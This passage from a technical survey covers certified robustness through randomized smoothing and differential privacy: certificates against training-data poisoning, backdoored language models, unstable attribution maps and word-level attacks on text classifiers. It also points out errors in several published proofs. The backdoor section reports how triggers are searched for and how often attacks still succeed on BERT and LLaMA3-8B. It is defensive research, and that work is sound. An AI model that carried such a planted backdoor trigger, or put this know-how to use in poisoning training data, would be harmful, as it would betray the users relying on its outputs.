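As with test images, a user whose training set may already contain poison can certify the region around that set.

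### Splitting the training set

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced, divides the training set into N parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. A planted record lands in only one part, so R planted records can corrupt at most R models. Replacing one record can corrupt two models if the rule depends on a record's contents, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another.

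The framework restates this as a random computation that draws one of the N parts. That makes it possible to combine the method with any noise on the test image, and here the result has a formula. Let f be the trade-off function of the test-time noise. A leader with share p keeps at least

$$\left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)f\!\left(\frac{1-p}{1-R/N}\right)$$

as long as 1 − p is no more than 1 − R/N.

Suppose the training data is split into 100 parts, the leader has 95% of the vote, and an attacker changes 10 records and moves the test image by σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. In the worst case, the changed records corrupt 10 models that had all voted for the leader. The other 90 models supplied the remaining 85 percentage points of its vote, so its share among them is 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. Moving the test image can lower that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.944) − 1), about 0.72. Those 90 models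 cast 90% of the vote, so the leader keeps at least 0.65 of the total. Without poisoning, it would keep at least 0.74.

With two labels, the leader wins as long as it keeps more than half. For the same 95% vote, the formula gives this trade between the two kinds of attack:

| Change to the test image | None | 0.5σ | σ | 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed training records that the label survives | 44 | 38 | 27 | 7 |

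Splitting the training data into more parts would allow the system to tolerate more poison, but each model would train on less data. With 100 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on only 500 pictures. The experiments reduced this problem by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the certificates assume that nobody had poisoned ImageNet.

### Noisy training

DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, can replace the partition. At every step, it selects each training example with a small probability γ. For each selected example, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit, adds the gradients up, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. A planted record can shift the sum by at most the limit, and only in the steps that include it.

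In the CIFAR-10 experiments, γ was 128/50,000 and the noise σ was 3 times the limit. At these settings, one step behaves almost like a Gaussian step with noise σ/γ, about 1,170. Eight passes through the data take about 3,125 steps, so by the rule for Gaussian steps the effective noise is 1,170/√3,125, or about 21 records. A vote of 0.95 to 0.05 then withstands roughly 34 added or removed records out of 50,000. After 15 passes, it withstands only about 25, because every extra step draws on the poisoned data again.

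The same rule combines training noise with Gaussian noise on the test image. With 20 changed training records and a vote of 0.95 to 0.05, the guarantee holds for changes to the test image of up to 1.34σ. For the same vote, the partition method with 100 parts gives a guarantee up to 1.22σ, so at this setting the choice of method depends mostly on which one trains more accurate models.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using certificates against poisoning alone and against joint attacks. For DP-SGD, it reports higher certified accuracy than earlier accounting based on Rényi divergence. Its accounting is black-box tight for added and removed records, so improving the certificates further would require information about the models beyond their votes.

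The comparison revealed an error in earlier work by Shijie Liu and colleagues, who certified DP-SGD with a Rényi bound. They assumed that changing r records moves the summed gradient by at most one clipping limit, but it can move by up to r times that limit. The corrected bound replaces the noise σ with σ/r. For plain Gaussian noise, this multiplies the divergence by r², or 100 for ten records. Published radii from the uncorrected bound are therefore unreliable.

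The corrected Rényi bound is valid but very pessimistic, because it treats every step that includes any of the attacker's records as if it included all of them. At the CIFAR-10 settings, a step includes at least one of ten planted records 2.5% of the time, and two or more only 0.03% of the time. The privacy profile accounts for how many records each step includes, which explains much of its advantage.

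In a further experiment on MNIST, the attacker could slightly alter existing training pictures instead of adding or removing them. The defence adds noise to the training pictures, and the proof multiplies the privacy profile by the total variation distance between the noise distributions around the original and altered pictures. For a change as large as the noise level, that factor is 0.38. This is correct for one picture, but if K pictures can each change by that amount, their combined change is √K times larger, and the factor must be calculated from that larger change. The theorem uses the single-picture factor, so its certificates for several pictures are safe only if the size limit applies to all the changes together.

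The main practical difficulty is the number of models, since every vote under DP-SGD requires a complete training run. By the usual confidence bound, 100 models that all agree can certify a prediction against only about 30 changed records at the settings above, and 1,000 models against about 50. The same models can be used for every test image and trained in parallel, so the method is practical for small networks. Training a current language model 100 times is infeasible, and fine-tuning one 100 times would certify only against changes to the fine-tuning data.

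### Private training does not make a model robust

DP-SGD protects a vote among many models from tampered training data, but it does not make one privately trained model stable when its test input changes. Lecuyer and colleagues had argued the second point from the definitions, and Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Augment then Smooth*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then applied ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 to the test images.

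| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images, without smoothing | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT (four versions) | 87.5–88.5% | 41.6–44.3% |

The ordinary model did badly too, so the main cause is the lack of noisy images in training rather than privacy. On MNIST, DP-SGD did slightly better than ordinary training, with 88.3% certified compared with 83.6%.

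DP-CERT, Wu and colleagues' method, adds the missing noise without weakening the privacy guarantee. It makes several noisy copies of each training image, averages their gradients, and shortens the average if it exceeds a set limit. One person's image therefore moves the sum of gradients by no more than that limit, however many copies are made. Smoothing at test time only post-processes the trained model, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee either. Simple Gaussian noise worked about as well as training on attacked images, which is much slower. DP-CERT also certified more than several earlier combined methods, including the one by Phan and colleagues, although the comparison figures came from an earlier publication.

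### Language models that arrive with a backdoor

Someone who downloads a language model can't randomise the training that produced it, so none of the training-time defences above applies if an attacker poisoned that training. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tries to certify such a model afterwards. The method adds noise to the weights of the top ten layers during fine-tuning, makes 20 copies with fresh noise, and has the copies vote on randomly edited versions of the text.

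The random editing concentrates on passages that are likely to be triggers. A search procedure identifies these by trying small changes in different parts of the text and measuring which ones shift the model's output most. According to He and colleagues, the resulting certificates cover changes to 29–37% of the words or word fragments on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 22–29% for TextGuard, an earlier certified defence.

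These certificates depend on assumptions that remove much of the problem. The proof assumes that the noisy, fine-tuned model gives the same answer on clean text as an unpoisoned model. He and colleagues say that a small enough learning rate approximately ensures this, but they don't prove it for a poisoned model. The proof also assumes that the search has found the trigger, and the theorem doesn't account for a search that misses it. With 20 unanimous votes at 95% confidence and a seven-word trigger, the random edits must hit each trigger word with a probability of at least 0.94.

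The search also uses the received text without adding noise. In Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, the first step adds its own noise and uses part of the budget. Here the attacker's words can influence the search without counting against the budget, so the composition argument doesn't apply.

The measured results are another reason for caution. Accuracy under any attack within the certified radius should be at least as high as the certified accuracy. For changes to 10% of the text, He and colleagues report certified accuracies of 78.9%, 81.2% and 74.7% on three datasets. But the defended accuracies against one actual backdoor attack on BERT, a small language model from 2018, were lower, at 73.3%, 79.4% and 72.4%. The two sets of figures are consistent only if the triggers took up more than a tenth of the text, or if the certified figures come from another model.

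The method did improve on the alternatives as an empirical defence. On the largest model tested, LLaMA3-8B, it cut the same attack's success rate to between 24% and 27%, compared with about 30% for TextGuard. Its margin over TextGuard was smaller than on BERT for all three datasets, falling from 7.5 percentage points to 3.1 on movie reviews, for example. An attack that still works a quarter of the time is a serious risk for a deployed model, regardless of the certified radius of its predictions.

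## Guarantees for explanations of a prediction

Many image classifiers provide an explanation as well as a label. The explanation is usually an *attribution map*, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. The simplest method, Simple Gradient, measures how fast the predicted label's score changes as each pixel changes. Other software often uses these maps. For example, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) mentions a medical system that uses them to mark signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

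A small change to an image can change the explanation map without changing the predicted label. A network's gradient, or slope, can differ sharply between two nearly identical images that get almost the same scores. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a photograph of a skin lesion. The attack moves the highlighted region without changing the classifier's diagnosis, so a doctor who relied on the map would examine the wrong patch of skin.

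Training a classifier to keep its labels stable under attack does little to keep its explanation maps stable. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of two MNIST classifiers, one trained ordinarily and one trained on attacked images to protect its labels. On average, 57.3% of the most important pixels stayed among the most important for the first classifier, and 58.5% for the second. Training directly against attacks on the map raised this above 80%, but gave no proven guarantee.

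### Certifying the most important pixels

The certified property is usually the *top-k overlap*, the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that remain among the top k after the attack. If 1,685 of the top 2,500 pixels remain, the overlap is 0.674. A map is β-top-k robust to attacks of size L if no permitted change can push the overlap below β. The measure uses ranks because programs normally rescale a map before displaying it, so the raw scores mean little. A highlight that moves by a few pixels can lose most of its overlap even though it looks much the same to a person.

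Levine and colleagues built the first certificate of this kind, Sparsified SmoothGrad. It makes many noisy copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each, sets the highest-scoring pixels in each map to 1 and the rest to 0, and averages the results. A pixel's final score is therefore the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top, a vote share like those in earlier sections.

The Gaussian bound for labels applies to each pixel's share separately. Two pixels with shares p and q therefore keep their order within the same exact radius as two labels, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

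Comparing the pixels ranked 70th and 130th is enough to certify that at least 70 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100. If fewer than 70 stayed, at least one of the first 70 would have dropped out, and at least 31 pixels from outside the top 100 would have come in. At least one of those 31 must have originally ranked 131st or lower, so it would have overtaken a pixel from the first 70. If the 70th pixel has a share of 0.9 and the 130th a share of 0.4, no attack smaller than 0.77σ can cause this.

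The method needs many noisy copies of the image because the bound has to hold for every pixel at once. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, 50 copies leave a margin of error of 0.395 on each share. Two pixels would then need shares at least 0.79 apart for the certificate to guarantee their order, even against a very small attack. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the margin to 0.031. They reported useful bounds on ImageNet for attacks of size 0.03 in the 2-norm. An attack of that size, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each value by about a fiftieth of one step on the 256-step scale.

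### From noise to a ranking

Liu and colleagues wanted certificates for other kinds of attack, above all for an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. Their method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, has four steps:

1. Add independent noise to every pixel value, T times, to get T noisy images.
2. Run an existing explanation method on each one.
3. Rank the pixels in each noisy map, and replace each pixel's value with a fixed score for its rank. The scores fall with rank and add up to 1.
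4. Average the T maps.

The proof goes through three theorems. One of them bounds the Rényi divergence between the noisy versions of the original and the altered image. Post-processing extends this bound to the noisy maps, so the explanation method itself needs no analysis. For Gaussian noise and a 2-norm attack of size L, the bound is the familiar αL²/(2σ²). (For Laplace noise and 1-norm attacks, the printed formula contains L/(√2σ) where the stated noise density gives √2L/σ. Anyone who copies it will get radii that are too large.)

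Another theorem carries the bound over to the averaged map, a property that Liu and colleagues call Rényi robustness. Since the scores add up to 1, the averaged map can be treated as a lottery that draws one pixel, with each pixel's score as its chance. Running the lottery takes one noisy map and a random draw from its scores, which is more post-processing. The two averaged maps therefore can't be further apart than the noisy images were. (The printed definition multiplies over the pixels where it should add. The appendix adds.)

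The remaining theorem calculates how far the map would have to move before the overlap fell below β. At least k₀ = ⌊(1 − β)k⌋ + 1 of the top k pixels would have to drop out. Let S contain the k₀ lowest-scoring pixels inside the top k and the k₀ highest-scoring ones outside it, and let mᵢ be the score of pixel i. The overlap is supposedly safe if the divergence is at most

$$-\ln\!\Big(2k_0\,\bar m+\sum_{i\notin S}m_i\Big),\qquad \bar m=\Big(\frac{1}{2k_0}\sum_{i\in S}m_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

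When k = 1, this bound is Li and colleagues' Rényi bound for labels. Both bounds assume that the attacker brings the competitors to a tie.

For labels, that is the smallest change that alters the outcome, but with more pixels it may not be. Suppose four pixels have scores in the proportion 10 : 1.1 : 1 : 1, and an attacker wants to push the first two out of the top two. As α approaches 1, tying all four requires a divergence of 0.587, but tying only the first, third and fourth requires 0.549. The second pixel can be left out of the tie because it only has to end up below the last two. So the published threshold can be too high when k₀ is larger than 1. The error is in the appendix, which assumes that the altered map with the smallest divergence keeps the pixels in their original order. A numerical search for the true minimum would repair this step.

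### The experiment on VOC2007

Liu and colleagues tested the method on VOC2007, a set of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They used VGG-16 as the image classifier and Simple Gradient as the explanation method. For each picture they made 50 noisy copies, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to a set amount. The table compares the measured overlap with the overlap the theorems were supposed to guarantee.

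| Largest change to any value | Measured overlap | Certified overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

Liu and colleagues searched for a change that disrupted the 2,500 most important pixels of the plain gradient map, then applied the same change to the defended maps. An attack aimed directly at the defended maps would probably do more damage, so the measured overlaps are likely higher than in the worst case.

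Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept about 10% more overlap than Sparsified SmoothGrad under the same attack, and the gap was larger with few noisy copies. The overlaps were 60.8% and 47.7% with 15 copies, and 65.7% and 57.0% with 30. One plausible reason is that a sparsified map has only T + 1 possible scores per pixel, so a small T leaves many ties, whereas scoring every rank separates the pixels more finely.

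The first row of the table is odd because a worst-case guarantee rarely comes within 0.002 of the result of a weak attack, especially in a setting where it is hard to prove anything with smoothing. By Levine and colleagues' calculation, 50 samples should also have left a large margin of error. A more basic problem with the certified column is how the proof handles many pixels.

### Adding the divergence over pixels

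For attacks measured in a p-norm with p above 2, Liu and colleagues replace Gaussian noise with noise from a generalized normal distribution. Its density is proportional to exp(−|z/s|ᵇ), where s sets the width and b the shape. Setting b to 1 gives Laplace noise, setting it to 2 gives Gaussian noise, and higher values give the density a flatter top and steeper sides. Liu and colleagues set b equal to p, so they use b = 4 for an attack measured in the 4-norm. For the maximum norm, they use a large even value of b, which is 10 in the experiment.

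Their lemma works out the divergence for one pixel value shifted by L, as α approaches 1. The theorem then uses that figure for the whole image. But divergences of independent noise add, so the correct total is a sum over all the values. For shape 4, if the attack changes value j by aⱼ, the total is

$$\sum_j\left[0.685\left(\frac{a_j}{\sigma}\right)^{2}+0.114\left(\frac{a_j}{\sigma}\right)^{4}\right].$$

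The theorem has 0.685(L/σ)² + 0.114(L/σ)⁴ instead. The second term is correct, because a 4-norm of L means the fourth powers add up to exactly L⁴. But the squares can add up to much more than L². If the attacker shifts all n values equally, the squares add up to √n L².

With 10,000 values and a shift of 0.1σ in each, the 4-norm of the attack is σ. The theorem gives a divergence of 0.80, but the true value is about 69. This problem doesn't arise for Gaussian noise and 2-norm attacks, because the divergence depends only on the sum of the squared shifts, which the 2-norm limits directly.

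The missing factor is even larger in the maximum norm. VGG-16 normally takes 224 × 224 colour pictures. For the first row of the table, with noise of shape 10, a shift of 0.02 adds about 0.068 to the divergence per value, or roughly 10,000 over the whole picture. The published bound, which includes an allowance for the maximum norm, gives 0.75. With the rank scores in the experiment, the threshold for losing the entire top k can't exceed about 15 for any map, so no overlap can be certified at a divergence of 10,000. Even a threshold of 15 would allow a shift of only 0.0008 per value, a fifth of one step on the 256-step scale.

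A simple example shows that the theorem itself is wrong, not just its proof. Suppose an explanation method highlights the left half of dark pictures and the right half of bright ones, with a sharp cutoff in average brightness. The average of 150,528 noisy values has a standard deviation of about 0.00026, so brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves the average by nearly 80 standard deviations. The attacker can therefore take a picture just on the dark side of the cutoff and move the highlight to the other half in practically every noisy copy, which reduces the overlap to zero. Yet if nearly all the score goes to the top k ranks, the published theorem would certify an overlap of up to 47% for the same picture and attack.

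This is the square-root-of-dimension barrier from the work on labels, and changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove it. Gaussian noise of the same strength gives a total divergence of about 3,000 for the 0.02 shift, so the noise that replaced it to handle maximum-norm attacks is over three times worse. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms*, by Bienstock, Polychroniadou and Wei, similarly finds that as the dimension grows, Gaussian noise has the lowest error of all additive noise at every meaningful level of privacy.

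No correction seems to have appeared. The preprint still has only its first version, from July 2021. The abstract of the 2022 journal version repeats the claim for every norm, including the maximum norm, as does a 2023 US patent, *Certifiably robust interpretation*. Later researchers have cited the extension without objecting. The certified overlaps in the table should be disregarded, along with the claim of a tighter maximum-norm bound than Sparsified SmoothGrad. The measured overlaps are unaffected because they don't depend on the proof.

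### The two bounds in the 2-norm

The Rényi approach gives valid certificates against 2-norm attacks once the tie calculation is repaired, but they can be much weaker than the older ones. In an idealised map with k = 2,500, each of the top 2,500 pixels ranks in the top 2,500 in 90% of noisy copies, each of the next 2,500 does so in 10%, and the rest never do. In this example, the certifier knows these shares exactly and gives an equal score to each of the top 2,500 ranks.

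To guarantee an overlap of 99%, Levine and colleagues' method compares a share of 0.9 with a share of 0.1 and certifies a radius of 1.28σ. The Rényi threshold certifies only 0.09σ. If the required overlap is 50%, the Rényi radius rises to 0.67σ, about half of 1.28σ.

The difference arises because the Rényi method bounds the lottery as a whole. An overlap below 99% means that 26 pixels have dropped out, which together hold about 1% of the total score. Replacing them barely changes the odds of a single draw, so a bound on the whole lottery can't exclude it. The older method bounds each pixel's vote separately, and each of the 26 votes would have to change a lot. For labels, treating the vote as a whole made the Rényi bound better than PixelDP's, but here it spreads the guarantee over thousands of pixels.

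### Certifying each pixel

A certified overlap of 70% doesn't identify which pixels will stay in the top K% under attack. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately. They mark the top K% of pixels in every noisy map as important, as in Sparsified SmoothGrad, and the rest as unimportant. If more than 75% of the noisy maps give a pixel the same label, no attack smaller than σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.67σ, can change its majority label. Otherwise, the certifier abstains on that pixel. The resulting picture uses three colours to show which pixels are reliably important, reliably unimportant or undecided.

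Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer. Two of the methods didn't run on the transformer. They used 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. With σ = 0.15, the certified radius was 0.10 in the 2-norm.

When applied to the input pixels, most gradient methods had almost no certifiable pixels, because their rankings changed from one noisy copy to the next. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better. RISE hides random parts of the picture and credits the visible pixels with the resulting score, so it already averages over random changes. LRP passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. All the methods were more stable when they explained the network's final layer, which gives a coarser map.

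The certificates cover the smoothed map, which can look different from the original method's map of the clean image. They don't cover the predicted label. A system can certify both the map and the label against the same attacks without dividing a privacy budget, because each guarantee holds for every permitted change, though their chances of a sampling failure add up.

### A stable map can be a useless one

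An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what the model used to make its prediction. A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A method that returned the same map for every image, regardless of what the model used, would have an overlap of 1 under any attack.

Anani and colleagues found something close to this in practice when they applied Simple Gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation to the final layer of ResNet-18. The two methods had among the highest shares of certified pixels, but their maps were nearly constant grid patterns. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, the researchers put four pictures of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, asked for an explanation of one class, and counted how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the matching quarter. The two methods did no better than chance. At the input layer, few pixels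 could be certified, but on several networks Simple Gradient was the best method at placing them in the right quarter.

A second test removed the certified pixels, most important first, and recorded how quickly the classifier lost confidence in its label. At the input layer, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drops, as a faithful map should. At the final layer, the uninformative grid patterns also caused steep drops, so a deletion test alone can make a poor map look faithful. Deleting pixels in a regular grid produces an image unlike the training images, which can lower the classifier's confidence even when the deleted pixels had no special role.

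Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by checking whether the top pixels fell inside the box a person had drawn around the object. Rényi-Robust-Smooth did better than Sparsified SmoothGrad on this test too. But the boxes mark where the object is, and the classifier may have relied on something else. If a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test.

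### Stability when more of the input is revealed

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) uses "stability" to mean something closer to faithfulness. An explanation here is a set of features, such as image patches or words in a text, marked as explanatory. The classifier receives only those features. The explanation is stable if revealing any further features, up to a limited number, leaves the prediction unchanged. To make this provable, the method smooths the classifier by randomly deleting features instead of adding noise. This also makes the method usable on language models. The paper reports a small loss of accuracy.

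Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) object in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that such certificates need heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They instead measure *soft stability*, the share of random additions that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by sampling, which works for any classifier and any attribution method. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 random additions are enough to estimate this share to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. They find that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing of earlier certificates, and they test the method on images and text.

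Soft stability can miss a single decisive feature. Suppose an explanation of a film review leaves out the word "not", along with 99 other words. If the test reveals four of those words at random, "not" is among them only 4% of the time. The explanation can have a soft stability of 96% even though revealing "not" reverses the prediction. It would fail the stricter guarantee, which covers every possible addition.

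## Text classifiers: guarantees against changed, deleted and inserted words

Gaussian noise can be added to the brightness of a pixel but not directly to a word, because a word isn't a number. However, a classifier turns each word into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and a certifier can add noise to the embeddings. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) did this with a different kind of noise for each of four operations: swapping synonyms, reordering, inserting and deleting words. The resulting certificates cover only limited changes to the vectors, and a single new word can change a vector beyond that limit. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out that embedding certificates typically don't cover even one arbitrary edit.

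Most text certifiers therefore randomise the words themselves and measure an attack by the number of words it changes. They count these changes in three main ways.

| Distance | What the attacker may do | A change it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Replace words with others from a fixed list | A misspelling |
| Substitutions | Replace up to r words with anything | One inserted word |
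| Edit distance | Insert, delete or replace up to r words | A full paraphrase |

A certificate's coverage depends heavily on which replacement words are allowed. If each word in a 100-word text has five listed synonyms, an attacker who swaps two words has about 124,000 options. If the attacker can choose any word from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 12 trillion options. Neither count includes insertions. A new word at the start shifts every later word by one place, so a position-by-position comparison would treat almost the whole text as changed.

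### WordDP and the exponential mechanism

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, treated a sentence as the database and its words as the records. Their method, WordDP, uses the *exponential mechanism*, a standard private way to choose from a list of options. Each option gets a score, and the mechanism picks an option with probability proportional to

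$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u}{2\,\Delta u}\right),$$

where u is the score and Δu is the most that any score can change between neighbouring inputs. This satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

WordDP draws at random from all the texts that an attacker could make from the input by swapping up to L words for synonyms. A text scores higher, and is more likely to be drawn, if the classifier treats it much like the input. The system averages the classifier's scores for each label over many draws. The certification test is PixelDP's with δ = 0, so the leading label's average must exceed e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. At ε = 1 with two labels, the leading label needs an average above 88%.

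Scoring every variant is impossible, because a 200-word text with one synonym per word has over 10²⁷ variants with exactly 20 swaps. WordDP therefore draws variants uniformly at random and weights each one's scores as the exponential mechanism would have. The published proof wrongly treats a normalising constant as equal for the original and the attacked text. This error is harmless because the constant cancels when two labels are compared on the same text.

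A more serious problem is that the exponential mechanism requires the same list of options for both neighbours, but WordDP builds its list around whichever text it receives. With L = 20, for example, a classifier could answer "positive" for any text within 20 swaps of a 200-word review and "negative" for everything else. Every variant of the original review is positive, so the review gets a certificate at any ε. If an attacker then swaps 20 words, WordDP draws variants of the attacked review. Nearly all of them differ from the original in more than 20 words, so the answer becomes "negative". The proof works only if the attacker may swap every word, because the two lists are then identical.

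The experiments used a small recurrent network (an LSTM) on IMDB film reviews and AG News articles. A synonym attack cut the network's accuracy from 88.4% to 17.2% on IMDB and from 91.8% to 19.4% on AG News. Among texts that WordDP certified, the best accuracy after the attack was 97.2% on IMDB but only 71.9% on AG News. Accuracy on those texts was close to 100% before the attack, and valid certificates should have kept it near that level. The flaw in the proof may explain the drop, or the attack may have used words outside the defender's lists, because it took synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and also swapped names. WordDP is historically interesting because it first linked differential privacy to text certificates, but its certified accuracies aren't reliable.

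### Measuring how far two synonym lists overlap

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), an earlier method, avoids this problem. It replaces every word at random with one from that word's list of up to 100 related words, and takes a vote over many such copies. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the synonym's list shares some fraction of its members with the original word's list. The product of these fractions over all the swapped words is the probability that the attack makes no difference to a random copy. If q is one minus that product in the worst case, no label's share of the vote can change by more than q, and the top label is safe if its lead exceeds 2q.

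For example, if an attacker swaps 20 words and each pair of lists has 99% in common, q is 0.18 and the lead must exceed 0.36. SAFER's proof doesn't mention privacy, but the random copies satisfy (0, q)-differential privacy, and PixelDP's test gives the same rule when ε = 0 and δ = q. Ye and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the two leading vote shares can do better.

SAFER can protect a text even if the attacker swaps every word. It builds each list by following chains of synonyms. If a chain has no more than 100 members, all of them share one list, and swapping one for another does not weaken the guarantee. With BERT as the classifier, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews against any number of listed swaps. An attack cut an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Longer lists overlap more but add more noise. For a smaller network, lists of 20, 100 and 1,000 words gave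 certified accuracies of 65.6%, 81.2% and 65.1%.

WordDP took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review and SAFER took 230. The WordDP paper attributes the difference to SAFER's comparison of the lists, the step that makes SAFER's certificate valid.

### Hiding most of the words

A defender rarely knows which synonyms an attacker will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks*, note that some attacks use up to 50 synonyms for a word, some generate synonyms with a language model and some misspell words. Random masking covers all of these because it masks most of the words in each copy of the text, so the few that the attacker altered are often hidden.

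Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved the guarantee for pixels. Suppose a text has N words, each copy shows k of them at random, and the attacker has altered r. The probability that a copy hides all the altered words is

$$\rho=\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

To compare the original and the attacked text, show the same k positions in both. With probability ρ the two copies are identical. Any set S of possible masked texts therefore satisfies

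$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;\Pr[M(x')\in S]+(1-\rho),$$

which is the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − ρ. The classifier's label is post-processing, so the attack can lower the leader's share by at most 1 − ρ and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The top label is safe if its lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ). Levine and Feizi reach this rule by counting, without privacy terms, though they describe it as analogous to PixelDP's.

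For a 100-word text with 10 words showing, the numbers are:

| Altered words | Chance that all are hidden | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.47 | No lead suffices |
| 20 | 0.10 | No lead suffices |

The last two rows would require a lead above 1, and a lead can't exceed 1 even if every copy gets the same label. A unanimous vote can withstand more altered words when fewer words show. It can withstand none if half the words show, 12 if 5 show, and 49 if only one shows.

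The rule is essentially the best possible using only vote shares. A classifier could give the leading label to every copy that shows an original word at the altered positions, and the runner-up's label to every copy that shows one of the attacker's replacements. The attack would then move the full 1 − ρ of the vote from the leading label to the runner-up.

How well a classifier works with only a few visible words depends on the task. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi showed the classifier only 45 of the 784 pixels and got about 97% accuracy, and they certified more than half of the images against any change to 8 pixels. News topics are also easy to recognise from fragments. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results on AG News for RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues' text version of Levine and Feizi's method. Accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden, while the number of altered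 words that the median text could withstand rose from one to five. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the median text could withstand two altered words. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents.

RanMASK's figures depend on a refinement that is not fully rigorous. The leading class can lose votes only on copies that show an altered word and that the classifier originally assigned to that class. It therefore loses at most β(1 − ρ), where 1 − ρ is the fraction of copies that show an altered word and β is the leading class's share of the vote among them. This bound is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker picks. In practice the certifier replaces β with the leading class's share among all copies, which assumes that the attacker's choice is unrelated to the vote.

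An attacker will choose the words that the classifier relies on. In the 100-word example with five altered words, suppose the leader has 90% of the vote. The approximation gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.416, or 0.525, on the leader's share after the attack, so the text is certified. But if every copy that shows any of the five words votes for the leader, β is 1 and the leader's share can fall to 0.484. The original rule without β avoids this error but certifies somewhat fewer texts.

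### Inserted and deleted words

Masking leaves a visible gap for every hidden word, so a text with an extra word never produces the same masked copy as the original. Deleting words at random and closing the gaps solves this problem, because if the extra word is deleted, the remaining text could also have come from the original.

Suppose a system deletes each word independently with probability d, and the leading label has share p. From a bound in Huang and colleagues, after dropping a negligible rounding term, the leader keeps at least:

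- p − (1 − dʳ) if the attacker replaces r words
- dʳp if the attacker inserts r words
- 1 − (1 − p)/dʳ if the attacker deletes r words

With d = 0.9, r = 5 and p = 0.95, these floors are 0.54, 0.56 and 0.92. Replacement is the worst case when there are two labels, so covering insertions and deletions as well doesn't weaken the guarantee. The proof matches the subsequences that two texts share and doesn't use privacy theory, but the bounds can be stated simply in privacy terms. Replacing r words gives δ = 1 − dʳ with ε = 0, as masking does. Inserting r words gives a one-sided guarantee with δ = 0 and ε = r ln(1/d), which is 0.53 here.

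*CERT-ED* (2024) used the same deletion rate, d, for all texts. With d = 0.9, even a unanimous vote guarantees the result against at most 6 replaced words, whether the text has 50 words or 500. AdaptDel raises the rate with length, so that about the same number of words remains from every long text. If it keeps about 23 words of a 500-word review, d is 0.954 and the limit is about 14 replaced words.

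As with image noise, a rate that depends on the input can invalidate a certificate. Here the attacker can influence the rate only by changing the length. The certifier checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r, and uses the correct rate for each resulting length. (The published pseudocode returns the first r that fails, which is one too many. The experiments seem to have used the correct value, since one of the reported average radii on IMDB is only 0.34.)

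Huang and colleagues compared the methods with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on four tasks: five-star ratings from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB, spam from SpamAssassin and unreliable news from LUN. AdaptDel+ also tunes the deletion rate for each range of text lengths. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the average certified radius in words, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

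| Method | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.3% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
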